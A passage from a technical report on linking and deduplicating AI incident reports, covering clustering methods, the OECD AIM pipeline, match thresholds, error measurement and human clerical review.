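The best grouping puts A with B and leaves C alone. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) describes a closely related method, weighted cluster editing, which adds and deletes links until no contradictions remain. Unlike the group-summary method, correlation clustering doesn't need the number of groups in advance. But even ten reports can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so for a large file a program has to look for a good grouping rather than the best one.

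Correlation clustering also needs scores for pairs that the search never proposed. A search might well leave out the pair A and C because one report is about Austin and the other about Dallas. If the program treated the missing score as zero, it would lose this evidence that the events are different, and putting all three reports together would total 3 and become the best grouping.

De Meer Pardo and Braschler find mistakes by running the matching model on these unscored pairs, which closure has joined without a direct link. If the model rejects many of the pairs in a group, the group probably contains a wrong link. People then label some pairs from the worst groups, and the model gets further training on those labels. The program also removes suspicious links and checks whether to restore some of them.

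In experiments, the method raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 24 points over ordinary pairwise matching. The experiments used entity records from multiple sources, so the gain may differ for news stories.

These rules all put each report in only one group, so none can group B with both A and C without merging the two events. First splitting B into its Austin and Dallas passages, as Gu and colleagues did with digests, would let the article support both incident records.

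### Adding reports one by one or regrouping the file

A database that follows the news usually adds reports as they arrive. Event Registry, the service that supplies AIM, describes its method as online clustering, which works this way. *NTS-CoT* (2026), a system for building timelines from news, also works this way. For each new summary, it retrieves similar earlier ones, has a language model judge whether each pair matches, and groups the new summary with its matches. This approach needs only a few comparisons per report, and existing records can keep their numbers.

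The disadvantage is that the same reports, with the same scores, can be grouped differently depending on the order in which they arrive. Under the complete-link rule, if A arrives first and B second, B joins A and C ends up alone. If C arrives first and B second, B joins C and A ends up alone.

Later evidence can also show that an earlier decision was wrong. Suppose a database had two records of the Amazon bear repellent accident, one based on articles that mention Robbinsville and one on articles that mention West Windsor. A regulator's report that named both places would match both records. A system that puts each new report in only one group would leave the duplicate in place. Letting a new report merge two groups could fix this, but then a report covering separate events in Austin and Dallas could wrongly merge them.

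A program that regroups the whole file can use all the evidence, regardless of the order of the records. Allmendinger and colleagues did this by forming loose clusters of records with nearby dates and somewhat similar wording, then having a language model divide each cluster into incidents. Because the model received all the records in a cluster together, it could identify one as a round-up and the others as descriptions of different events. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explores this approach for entity records.

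Records that AIID's or AIAAIC's editors had kept separate got a more careful check. The model compared them in pairs. Whenever it judged a pair to be the same incident, two more runs repeated the comparison without being given the first verdict, and the majority of the three runs decided the result. If each run wrongly matched 5% of non-matching pairs and the errors were independent, this would reduce the rate to about 0.5%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The extra runs checked only positive verdicts, so they could not recover a match that the first run had missed.

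Wen and colleagues also grouped a whole collection of articles at once. They linked articles that mentioned the same event, then used the Leiden algorithm to find densely connected parts of the resulting network. They wanted to find articles with closely related stories, so one group can contain several events. An incident database could start from such a group but would still have to divide it into separate incidents.

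Regrouping can change which reports an incident number refers to, which may cause trouble for researchers who have already cited it. A database can reduce this problem by publishing its decisions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate entries, leaving 487 records. It preserves each merge decision and the record each candidate belongs to, so users can trace how it reached that total.

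### How AIM groups the news

AIM combines several of these methods. The OECD has used the following process since November 2024:

1. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an event. According to Leban, Fortuna and colleagues, in *Event Registry*, a cluster can include articles in different languages. AIM retrieves the clusters with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
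2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini checks a summary of each cluster and removes those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify the individual articles, using their content instead of the summary. The cluster takes the most common label among its articles, and AIM drops it if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
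4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles. AIM takes these from different outlets, favouring the highest-ranked outlets in each country.
5. AIM computes an embedding of the summary and retrieves the ten existing events with the most similar summaries. o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If nothing is similar enough, AIM creates a new entry.

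Event Registry groups articles into events in the first step, and AIM groups those events in the last. The OECD's methodology doesn't explain how Event Registry decides that two articles belong together, although that decision determines most of what an AIM entry contains. The methodology gives two figures for the daily output of incidents and hazards, around 10 and around 30.

The process runs every day on events from one to four days earlier. The OECD chose the four-day limit on adding articles to capture the peak of media coverage and to give Event Registry time to process it. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events.

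Four days is enough time for the first reports of a robotaxi crash to appear, but lawsuits, recalls and official investigations almost always come later. AIID's editors would add reports of these to the original record. AIM can add them to the original entry only if the similarity check in the last step matches them to it.

### Whether the similarity check can repair late splits

A cluster of articles about a trial could in principle join an entry from two years earlier, because the OECD's methodology sets no age limit on the ten existing events that AIM retrieves.

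Some late articles may never reach the check. Event Registry's *What are events?* defines an event as a significant happening that multiple news sources report, though it also says a cluster can contain a single article. A follow-up that appears in only one local newspaper might therefore never become an event. An article about a council meeting could also fail AIM's filters if it says little about the original harm. In both cases AIM would miss the follow-up without creating a duplicate.

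If the articles do form a new event, the original entry has to be among the ten that AIM retrieves. AIM writes an entry's summary when it creates the entry, so the summary reflects the first few days of coverage. For Austin, the March summary would be about a car and an ambulance, while the April coverage was about a dispute over a meeting. Other Waymo entries could also fill the ten places, and this becomes more likely as AIM adds more of them.

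Then o3-mini has to recognise the match from the summaries. The original event's date would be a strong clue, but only if the later summary includes it. If retrieval and recognition each succeeded nine times out of ten, about one late event in five would still become a duplicate.

The check failed for Austin, since AIM created a separate April entry. The two entries don't show whether the March entry was missing from the top ten or whether o3-mini rejected it. This case also doesn't show how often the check fails, because when it works there is no second entry to notice.

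The OECD gives no error rate for Event Registry's clustering or for AIM's similarity check. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method AIM used before November 2024, reports 89% precision and 90% recall. Those figures measure how well a model detected AI incidents in news text, not how well the system grouped articles about the same incident. Mengesha and colleagues think the four-day window probably has a real effect on AIM's totals, but they do not estimate the size of that effect.

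Replacing o3-mini with a newer model might improve the final decision, but it would not help when the right entry is missing from the top ten. Updating each summary as new articles arrive would address that problem more directly. So would searching the stored articles along with the summaries, because an article about the Austin meeting could then match an earlier article that mentioned the same complaints, even if the entry's original summary left them out.

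## Setting thresholds and measuring linkage errors

Once a program has scored a pair of reports, somebody has to decide what score is high enough to link them. If this threshold is too low, the program links reports of different events, and if it is too high, it fails to link some reports of the same event. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds and left pairs that scored between them for a person to decide.

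### The two-threshold rule

Under Fellegi and Sunter's rule, a program links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower threshold and sends the rest to clerical review. The designer sets the thresholds by choosing two error rates: μ, the share of non-matching pairs that the program may link, and λ, the share of matching pairs that it may reject.

The designer ranks every possible pattern of agreement from highest to lowest by m/u, the pattern's probability among matches (m) divided by its probability among non-matches (u). The designer then marks patterns as links from the top down until their u probabilities add up to μ, and as rejections from the bottom up until their m probabilities add up to λ. The remaining patterns go to review.

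Suppose a program compares the company, date and object, and each field agrees in 90% of matches and 10% of non-matches. If the fields are independent, the patterns have these probabilities:

| Fields that agree | Share of matches | Share of non-matches | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 729 |
| Any two | 24.3% | 2.7% | 9 |
| Any one | 2.7% | 24.3% | 1/9 |
| None | 0.1% | 72.9% | 1/729 |

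With μ at 0.1% and λ at 2.8%, the program links pairs that agree on all three fields and rejects those that agree on one or none. Reviewers get the pairs that agree on two, which are 24.3% of the matches and 2.7% of the non-matches. If the designer lowers λ to 0.1%, pairs that agree on one field also go to review, and reviewers get 27% of the matches and 27% of the non-matches. If μ and λ are both 2.8%, no pairs go to review.

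Sometimes the chosen error rates fall between the rates that two patterns would give. To reach a μ of exactly 0.2%, for example, the program would have to link one in 27 of the two-field pairs at random. Designers can avoid this random linking by choosing the thresholds first, because Fellegi and Sunter show that any two thresholds are optimal for some pair of error rates.

### What the theorem proves

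Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given values of μ and λ, no other rule sends a smaller share of pairs to review. A pattern with a higher m/u gives more correct links for the same number of wrong ones, so swapping the two would improve any rule that links a lower-ranked pattern and sends a higher-ranked one to review.

The theorem assumes the probabilities of the patterns are known. If the estimates are poor, the program may rank the patterns wrongly, and its real error rates will differ from the chosen ones. The theorem doesn't require the fields to be independent, though independence matters for the usual shortcut of adding up a match weight for each field.

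Missing details also make thresholds harder to set. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) notes that both the probabilities and the thresholds change with each combination of missing fields. Two reports that name no place would need different thresholds from two that do, and AI incident reports have many such gaps.

The theorem also treats every review as equally undesirable and considers each pair separately. It doesn't account for how the harm from a false merge compares with the harm from a false split. Fellegi and Sunter point out that the best rule would change if the aim were to minimise all errors or some general loss.

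### Thresholds from costs

Tepping (1968), in *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records*, proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a false merge costs 4, a false split costs 1 and a review costs 0.2, and reviewers are always right. For a pair with match probability p, the expected costs are:

cost of linking = 4 × (1 − p)

cost of rejecting = p

cost of review = 0.2

The program should link reports when p is above 0.95, because the expected loss from linking, 4 × (1 − p), is then less than the 0.2 loss from review. It should reject the link when p is below 0.2, because rejecting then has a lower expected loss than review. It should send everything in between to review.

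Without reviewers, the program should link pairs with a match probability above 0.8. At that threshold, linking and rejecting have the same expected cost, which is also 0.8. No pair has a higher expected cost under this rule, so a review that costs more than 0.8 is never worthwhile.

In the earlier Amazon example, the program would link the two reports of the New Jersey accident, which had a match probability of 99.8%. It would send the pair involving the Texas accident to review, because dependence between the fields had raised its probability to 22%. With a better estimate of 3%, the program would reject that pair.

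Tepping tested the method on magazine subscription orders, which a publisher had to match with its existing subscribers. The publisher's staff put the cost of a wrong link at $6.01 and of a missed one at $2.59. Besides linking or rejecting a pair, they could treat it as a match or a non-match for the time being while they looked for more information. The cheapest actions were:

| Match probability | Action |
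|---|---|
| Above 0.92 | Link |
| 0.64 to 0.92 | Link for now and investigate |
| 0.19 to 0.64 | Keep separate for now and investigate |
| Below 0.19 | Reject |

For a sample of about 192,000 pairs, Tepping's choice of an action for each class of pairs reduced the expected cost from about $1,800 under the publisher's original rule to about $950. One class contained 544 pairs, of which 87.5% were matches. The original rule linked them all, and the 68 wrong links cost $408.68. Linking all 544 pairs provisionally and investigating would have cost $272. Tepping chose the actions and estimated the savings from the same sample, so the savings on new orders might have been smaller.

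Weighing the harm from each type of error leads to a good threshold only if the program's probabilities are realistic. vigiMatch, which detects duplicate drug reports in VigiBase, originally used a threshold based on the estimated score distributions of duplicates and non-duplicates. According to Barrett and colleagues, that threshold was unstable and tended to rise over time. VigiBase's operators replaced it with the average score of known duplicates. If those scores are spread evenly around the average, the new threshold misses about half of them.

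### Different uses need different thresholds

Resnick (2017) describes the upper cut-off as the score above which pairs are "almost certainly" matches, and notes that what counts as almost certain may depend on how people will use the linked records. The illustrative costs below show how far the thresholds can move.

| Use | False merge | False split | Review | Keep separate below | Link above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
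| Basic example | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 95% |
| Editor's duplicate warning | None | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | Never |
| Official count | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| Urgent alert | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 97.5% |

When the program detects a possible duplicate, it prompts an editor to look at the existing record and never merges anything itself. Looking takes little time, so it makes sense to show a warning even when the chance of a match is only 5%, although 19 out of 20 warnings at that threshold would be wrong.

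For an official count, a false merge lowers the total by one and a false split raises it by one, so it might be reasonable to weight the two errors equally. An office that publishes once a year also has time for more reviews.

A regulator might receive an urgent alert that the same product has failed three times. A false merge could hide the third failure, while a false split might only cause an unnecessary call to the company. Review would also delay the alert. The system should therefore treat most uncertain pairs as separate events, perhaps provisionally, as in Tepping's scheme, so that someone can check them after the alert has gone out.

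### When matches are rare

Suppose 1,000 new reports arrive at a database with 1,460 incidents. Pairing each report with each incident gives 1.46 million pairs. If 700 of the reports belong to existing incidents, there are 700 true matches and 1,459,300 non-matches. A program with 95% recall finds 665 of the matches. If it also links 0.1% of the non-matches, it makes 1,459 wrong links, and its precision is 665/2,124, or about 31%.

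This program classifies 99.9% of the pairs correctly, yet it makes more wrong links than there are new reports. To reach 95% precision with the same recall, it could make only 35 wrong links, or about one for every 42,000 non-matching pairs. Precision would also fall as the database grew, to about 19% with twice as many incidents and the same error rates.

Fellegi and Sunter's thresholds don't limit the total number of false links, because μ is only the share of non-matches that are wrongly linked. A μ of 0.1% may be strict enough for a few hundred pairs but is far too loose for a million. VigiBase's new model for drug reports wrongly flagged only about two random pairs per billion, yet its precision was 54%.

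The rarity of matches also changes what a score means. *RiskNet* links reports at a threshold of 0.20, but it trained its model on pairs of which one in four matched, compared with about one in 26 in the test data. If the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data, a score of 0.20 would correspond to a match probability of only about 3% in the test data.

Blocking reduces the number of non-matching pairs the program compares. Suppose it leaves 20 candidate incidents for each new report and keeps 98% of the true matches. The program then compares 20,000 pairs, of which 686 are matches. With the same recall and false match rate as before, it would make 652 correct links and 19 wrong ones, for a precision of 97%.

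That is too optimistic, because the pairs that blocking removes are mostly easy to reject. The remaining non-matches may share a company, a city and a month, and the program will wrongly link a larger share of them. *RiskNet*'s model wrongly linked about 3.1% of the non-matches that its own search had ranked highly. At that rate, the program would make about 600 wrong links, and its precision would be 52%.

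Blocking also rejects some true matches without comparing them, which raises λ above the level the designer chose. Fellegi and Sunter recommend allowing for this when setting the thresholds, so that the combined error rates are still acceptable.

### Pairs, reports and incidents

Pair precision and recall give most of their weight to large incidents, because these contain far more links. Suppose a collection has one incident with 40 reports and 100 incidents with three reports each. The large incident has 780 links, and the 100 small ones have 300 in total. A system that grouped the large incident correctly but left every other report unlinked would have a recall of 72%, despite failing on 100 of the 101 incidents.

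B-cubed precision and recall are averages across all reports, with each report weighted equally. A report's precision is the share of reports in its group that describe the same event, counting the report itself. Its recall is the share of all reports of its event that are in its group.

In the earlier example of ten reports, the system left one report about event A on its own and grouped the single report about D with the two about C.

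| Reports | Number | Precision of each | Recall of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a group of three | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A, on its own | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average | 10 | 87% | 85% |

The pair measures for the same result were lower, with a precision of 78% and a recall of 70%. The two kinds of measure can also rank systems differently. In the collection with one large incident, two different mistakes would give these results:

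| Mistake | Pair recall | B-cubed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the large incident into two groups of 20 | 63% | 94% |
| Leaving every report of the 100 small incidents on its own | 72% | 41% |

For counting incidents, the first mistake is much better because it adds one to the total, while the second adds 200. B-cubed scores the first mistake as less serious, but pair recall does not. However, B-cubed gives a nonzero score even to a system that never links anything. On the 815 AIID incidents and 3,805 reports in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, that system would have a B-cubed precision of 100% and a recall of 21%.

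A large incident still has more weight in B-cubed because it has more reports. *RiskNet* uses a measure that gives every true incident the same weight. It pairs each incident with at most one of the system's groups, choosing the pairs that give the best overall result. For each pair, it divides twice the number of shared reports by the total size of the incident and the group, then averages the results over all true incidents. In the ten-report example, A scores 0.86, B scores 1, C scores 0.8 and D scores 0, because the group containing D's report is paired with another incident. The average is 0.66, lower than the B-cubed figures because D's zero has the same weight as the other scores.

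### Checking the links a system made

Checking a random sample of a system's links gives an estimate of its precision. Kolomiiets (2026) did this for *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, a collection of aviation accident records from 128 sources. Most of its links come from exact matches, such as the same aircraft registration on the same date. A scoring program made another 3,441 merges, and all 60 in a random sample of these were correct.

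Some of the 3,441 merges may still be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to 5.96%, or 205 false merges, because a sample of 60 would contain no errors about 2.5% of the time at that rate. To bring the upper limit below 1%, Kolomiiets would have had to check 368 merges without finding an error.

Which links are sampled also matters. An earlier sample of 40 contained no errors, but it had missed whole categories of difficult pairs. Kolomiiets then sampled one of those categories, accidents with few deaths involving mass-produced aircraft flown by large operators, and found four false merges in 30 links. In one, the program had merged the crashes of two C-47 transport planes, one in Indiana and the other in Burma, which belonged to the same air force and crashed on the same day with the same number of deaths.

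Checks of a program's merges can also rely on the same evidence the program used. For 53 of the 60 merges in the final sample, the deciding evidence was a matching registration and date, which the scoring rule already weighted most heavily. Only the other seven provided independent evidence. Kolomiiets did not sample the exact matches, so their error rate is unknown.

Maintainers of an AI incident database could sample its links in a similar way, taking separate samples from groups where they expect false merges, such as robotaxi incidents in one city. To get an overall error rate, they would have to weight each sample's error rate by the number of links in that group.

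### Estimating the links a system missed

Missed links are harder to measure because they are hidden among a huge number of correctly rejected pairs. In the example with 1.46 million pairs, an editor who checked 500 randomly chosen rejected pairs and found no matches could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of rejected pairs were matches. That would still allow for about 8,700 missed links, twelve times the number of true matches in the example.

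Sampling by score is more efficient. If 4,000 pairs scored just below the threshold and 8 of the 200 checked were matches, the program probably missed about 160 links in that range. But this estimate doesn't cover pairs that the program never scored. Kolomiiets' scoring program compared only accidents with at least two deaths. Of the 62,674 accident records without a usable registration, 74% had fewer than two known deaths, so any duplicates among them are still in the data.

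Another approach starts with events instead of pairs. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) describes how to pick records at random, find all other records of the same entity, and compare the complete group with the system's result. Suppose an editor picks one report and finds that its event has five reports, four in one incident record and one in another. The event has ten true links, and the database made six of them.

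An event with five reports is five times as likely to come up in such a sample as an event with one, so the estimate has to correct for the number of reports per event. The paper provides formulas for unbiased estimates and concludes that reviewing whole groups is much more efficient than reviewing pairs. The editor still has to find all the reports, and may miss the same ones the database missed if they use the same search tool.

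Duplicates already identified by another source can also be used to test recall, as the regulators' lists were for VigiBase. But the regulators had details that VigiBase lacks, so even a careful person using only VigiBase could not have recognised every duplicate.

Barrett and colleagues also compared two models without knowing how many duplicates existed. Both processed the same stream of random pairs, and the newer model found about 40% more true duplicates per billion pairs. Its recall is probably higher by about the same proportion, although that estimate is based on only 54 and 41 duplicates.

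If two independent methods search for the same links, their overlap gives an estimate of the total number of true links. Suppose one method finds 80 true links, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second method found 60% of the first method's links, so it probably found about 60% of all true links, which makes the total about 100. Together the methods found 92, so they missed about eight.

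This estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same links. Gupta's seven blocking methods, for example, all missed the same links far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Kolomiiets considered a similar calculation to estimate how many accidents were missing from every source, but rejected it because the two global lists it would have compared were already part of the collection. AI incident databases have the same problem when one reuses another's records.

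### Published error rates for AI incident databases

*RiskNet* gives the most detailed published measurements, based on reports that AIID's and AIAAIC's editors had already grouped. It reports a pair precision of about 51%, a recall of 82% and an accuracy of 96.3%, which is barely above the 96.2% that a program would get by linking nothing. After the strict grouping rule removed many wrong links, the average overlap between incidents and groups was 0.895. *RiskNet* does not report B-cubed.

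The good result for the final groups may not hold for the rest of the dataset. The test used only reports from the two edited databases, while about 97% of *RiskNet*'s reports come from two large news collections, one in English and one in Chinese. A larger collection also contains more similar but unrelated events for the model to confuse.

Neither of the two tests of search tools on AIID's reports included reports of new incidents, so their results can't be converted into rates of false merges and false splits. The OECD has published no error rate for AIM's grouping of articles.

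*Scheming in the wild* adjusted its method after spot checks and reviewed 14 widely shared incidents by hand. It warns that its total could be slightly too high or too low, but doesn't estimate either error. Allmendinger and colleagues compared their language model's labels with a human's for 100 incidents and found very close agreement. The labels covered details such as the type of risk and the company responsible, so the comparison tested how well the model described an incident after grouping, not whether it had grouped the right records.

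## Human review and the correction of mistaken links

A person reviews pairs that score between a program's two thresholds. At AIID, editors also decide where every new report belongs, even when a program has suggested an answer.

### What an AIID editor does

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to enter the source as a report first and then decide which incident it supports. To check whether the database already has the event, the editor searches the incident summaries and the pages for the companies and systems involved. Useful search terms include places, names of court cases, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases from the source.

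For the Spectrum story about Austin's public meeting, a search for "Waymo" would return many incidents, and a search for the meeting might return none. Searching for "Austin" and "ambulance" together would find Incident 1543, because both words are in its title. The editor also has to open the source, since a search snippet may omit the detail that distinguishes two events.

If the database already has the event, the editor enters that incident's number on the submission form. If the event is new, the editor leaves the field blank so that a new incident can be created. If it is unclear whether the event is new, the guide's instruction is "do not guess", and the editor keeps the report and asks for editorial review. The language model that Allmendinger and colleagues used had no option to request review and had to keep uncertain records separate.

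The guide's final checklist includes a novelty test, which a record passes only if the database doesn't already contain the event as an incident or a variant. By then the editor has established the date, the harmed parties and the system, so a second search can use details that were missing from the first. Editors who search a downloaded copy of the database must confirm the result on the live site, because the copy may be out of date.

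### How well people judge pairs

No published study seems to have measured how often AIID's editors agree on whether two reports describe the same event. The best evidence on human review comes from medical records.

*Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets* used four collections of records in Indiana, with 15,000 to 16,500 pairs from each. Two reviewers judged every pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 1.8% to 13.6% of pairs, depending on the collection. The rate was highest when matching patients to a national death register, whose records were fairly complete but had fewer kinds of detail to compare.

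Most reviewers disagreed with their partners on 1% to 5% of pairs, but one disagreed on 59% of the pairs from the death register. The researchers suggest that this reviewer may have been clicking the wrong button or reluctant to declare matches. The problem occurred even though all the reviewers had trained on 200 pairs with agreed answers.

These disagreements also affect a program's measured performance. When the researchers counted every disputed pair as a non-match, their program's recall rose and its precision fell significantly in all four collections, even though its links were the same.

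Reviewers can also differ in how readily they accept a match. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, three people judged the same 5,740 potential matches in Laos. Individually, they accepted 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240, but all three accepted only 3,191 of the same matches, so they must have disagreed about at least 218.

Simple agreement can look high when most pairs are obvious non-matches. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which removes the agreement they would expect by chance:

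kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each rejected 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Reviewers with the same rejection rates who agreed on 95% of pairs would have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *A simple sampling method for estimating the accuracy*, seven reviewers judged synthetic records for which the researchers knew the right answers. The reviewers' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several reviewers, was 0.601, yet the estimates of precision and recall based on their judgments were relatively close to the true values. Because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall rate, reviewers who are good enough to measure a system may still leave many individual links wrong.

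Agreement between reviewers also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System* checked the decisions of a program and its reviewers against patients' National Health Service numbers, which the program had not used. Together, the program and reviewers missed 5 of 1,071 true matches and made 2 wrong links. In both wrong links, the name, date of birth, sex and address agreed, so the health service number may have been wrong instead.

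AI incident reports rarely contain details as distinctive as a date of birth plus an address, so reviewers are unlikely to match them as well as records that do. Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, tested themselves on difficult samples of 100 matches and 100 non-matches. Which details they could see mattered more than how varied the pairs were. They also seemed to rely on a mental picture of what a match looks like. An editor who expects reports of the same event to have similar dates could wrongly reject a link to a story about a lawsuit two years later.

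### Agreement among people who label AI incidents

Several studies have measured agreement on other questions about AI incidents. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had two people label incidents involving children. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers judged whether a language model had correctly identified the work tasks involved in each incident. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified the causes of failures in a service that runs AI models.

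| Study | Question | Incidents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of failure | 150 | 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Possible worst case | 150 | 0.58 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Whether the model's labels were right | 100 | 0.89 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause | 31 | 0.89 |

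The first two figures are Krippendorff's alpha, and the others are kappa, a related measure. For alpha, 0.8 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. The engineers had only four causes to choose from, which probably made agreement easier.

Some of these labels would serve as evidence in a match, though none of the figures is an error rate for matching. If two people read the same article and disagree about what failed, a difference in the recorded cause is weak evidence that two reports describe different events. The identity of the company can also be uncertain. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models identify who had deployed each AI system, kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 over three runs.

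### When a suggestion sways the reviewer

The two researchers in the workplace study could see the language model's answers while judging them, so their high agreement may partly reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output without checking it properly.

The same thing could happen when an editor sees a ranked list of incidents. The top suggestion from the best search model in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* would probably be right about 75% of the time once reports of new incidents are included, frequently enough for an editor to start accepting it without checking.

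An editor whose search finds nothing can make the opposite mistake and conclude that an event is missing when it isn't. Atherton and McGregor therefore require editors to search the incident list, the relevant company and system pages, likely aliases and, where available, a copy of the database before they conclude this. They also require editors to check anything an AI tool supplies against the source. These precautions are sensible, but the guide gives no evidence of how well they work.

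Some review procedures make the bias more likely. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, which used records from Rio de Janeiro, the second reviewers knew the first process's decisions and could agree or disagree with them. The second reviewer for *The Agent Incident Registry* also saw the existing labels. The registry reports no agreement figure because the second review was not an independent check.

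Hiding the program's score is an obvious remedy, but none of these studies tested this by comparing reviewers who saw a score with reviewers who didn't. A database could run the test by hiding the scores for a random half of its pairs and having a separate group of editors establish the right answers. Editors would still need to see the candidate matches, but the test could show these in random order so that their ranking doesn't hint at the scores.

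Planting pairs with known answers would show whether a particular reviewer has stopped checking. AIID could take a report that already belongs to an incident, remove that incident from the suggestions and see whether an editor accepts one of the others. Twenty such tests would probably expose a reviewer who is wrong more than half the time. They would give only a rough estimate for a better reviewer, because 3 mistakes in 20 are consistent with a true error rate from about 3% to 38%.

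### Where to spend review time

Reviewers usually check the pairs whose scores are closest to the threshold. *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, for example, tests designs that send between 5% and 20% of pairs on either side of the threshold to two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. This works if the program's scores reliably show where it is likely to be wrong.

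The match probabilities that a linking program assigns may not be accurate. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, scored 478,307 candidate pairs from 50,000 records of people whose true identities they knew. They ranked the pairs by score and divided them into ten bands. In the sixth band, the program gave pairs an average match probability of 2%, but 71% of them were matches. A reviewer who looked only at pairs with probabilities near 50% would have missed nearly 38,000 true matches in that band alone. Checking a small sample from every band would have revealed the problem.

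Lam and colleagues also direct reviewers to records with several plausible matches. They calculate a record's number of effective candidates by taking the entropy of the match probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and raising *e* to that power. Suppose an article describes a Waymo that blocked emergency crews but doesn't name the city. If incidents in Austin and Dallas are equally likely matches, the article has two effective candidates. If one incident has a 98% probability and two others have 1% each, the article has about 1.1.

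The larger review design covered 22.9% of the pairs and the smaller one 7.2%, or 69% fewer. With the smaller design, the average error in the estimated share of matches rose from 4.2 to 9.3 percentage points. The error rose from 11 to 23 points in the fifth band but stayed at about one point or less in the top three. The smaller design is therefore reasonable for someone who mainly wants to check the links a program accepts automatically, but poor for someone looking for missed links.

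Even the larger design's error was surprisingly high for a sample of 109,479 pairs. It was almost identical in all five runs, with an average of 4.24 points and a maximum of 4.28. An error of this size from random sampling would normally vary more between runs, so most of it probably comes from a bias in the method. The simulation also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

A database should also consider how much damage a wrong link would do. If a link has match probability *p* and joins groups of *a* and *b* reports, the expected number of wrong pairs is:

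(1 − p) × a × b

A link with a 95% match probability that joins groups of 20 and 10 reports creates 200 pairs, an expected 10 of them wrong. A 60% link between two single reports creates only 0.4 expected wrong pairs. In a search tool, where each wrong pair may mislead a reader, the more certain link is therefore the higher priority for review. If the reports are used to count incidents, the less certain link takes priority, because either false merge lowers the total by one and that link is more likely to be false.

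An unusually large group of linked records can be a sign of mistaken links. The Rio de Janeiro researchers sent cases to manual review when one person had five or more repeated records in the hospital data. An incident database would need a much higher limit, because famous events can legitimately have dozens of reports.

### Active learning

In active learning, a program shows a reviewer the pairs of reports it classifies with the least certainty, retrains on the answers and then selects the next pairs. This repeats until the review budget runs out.

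In an ideal case, choosing which pairs to review means that far fewer answers are needed. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 pairs by score, and every match scores higher than every non-match. The program can find the boundary between them with about ten answers if it has a reviewer judge the middle pair, then keeps halving the remaining range. If the pairs were chosen at random, the reviewer would have to judge nearly all of them to locate the boundary as exactly. But a wrong answer about the first pair would put the boundary in the wrong half.

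In real data, matching and non-matching pairs overlap, so active learning saves fewer labels than it would if they were cleanly separated. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) combined active learning with a limited budget for human review. Some of the resulting links were better than the best initial threshold could have produced without review. The benefit shrank as reviewers made more mistakes, and mistakes may be more common here because reviewers see partly masked data. The experiments measured link quality rather than how many labels active learning saved.

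Active learning can also miss confident mistakes. It might never select the pairs in Lam and colleagues' sixth band for review, because the program had already classified most of them as non-matches with high confidence. Reviewing some randomly chosen pairs as well would help catch such mistakes. It would also provide a fair sample for estimating error rates, since the pairs that active learning selects are unusually difficult.

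### Merging entities

Besides incidents, AIID keeps shared records of entities, such as companies, people, products and groups of victims. Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun (2025) report in *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation* that AIID's editors were still matching these by hand in April 2025. The three students used embeddings to sort entity names into 100 clusters, which can group related names but doesn't establish that any two belong to the same company.

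The 2026 guide describes a merge tool that only editors can use. It suggests pairs with similar names, and editors can adjust how similar the names must be or choose two records themselves. The editor decides which record to keep and confirms the merge. The tool then updates every reference to the other record, retires that record and redirects its identifier to the record that was kept.

Atherton and McGregor warn that a parent company and its subsidiary, a company and its product, or two institutions with generic names may receive a high similarity score. After a merge, the editor should open both the surviving page and the retired address, then check several affected incidents.

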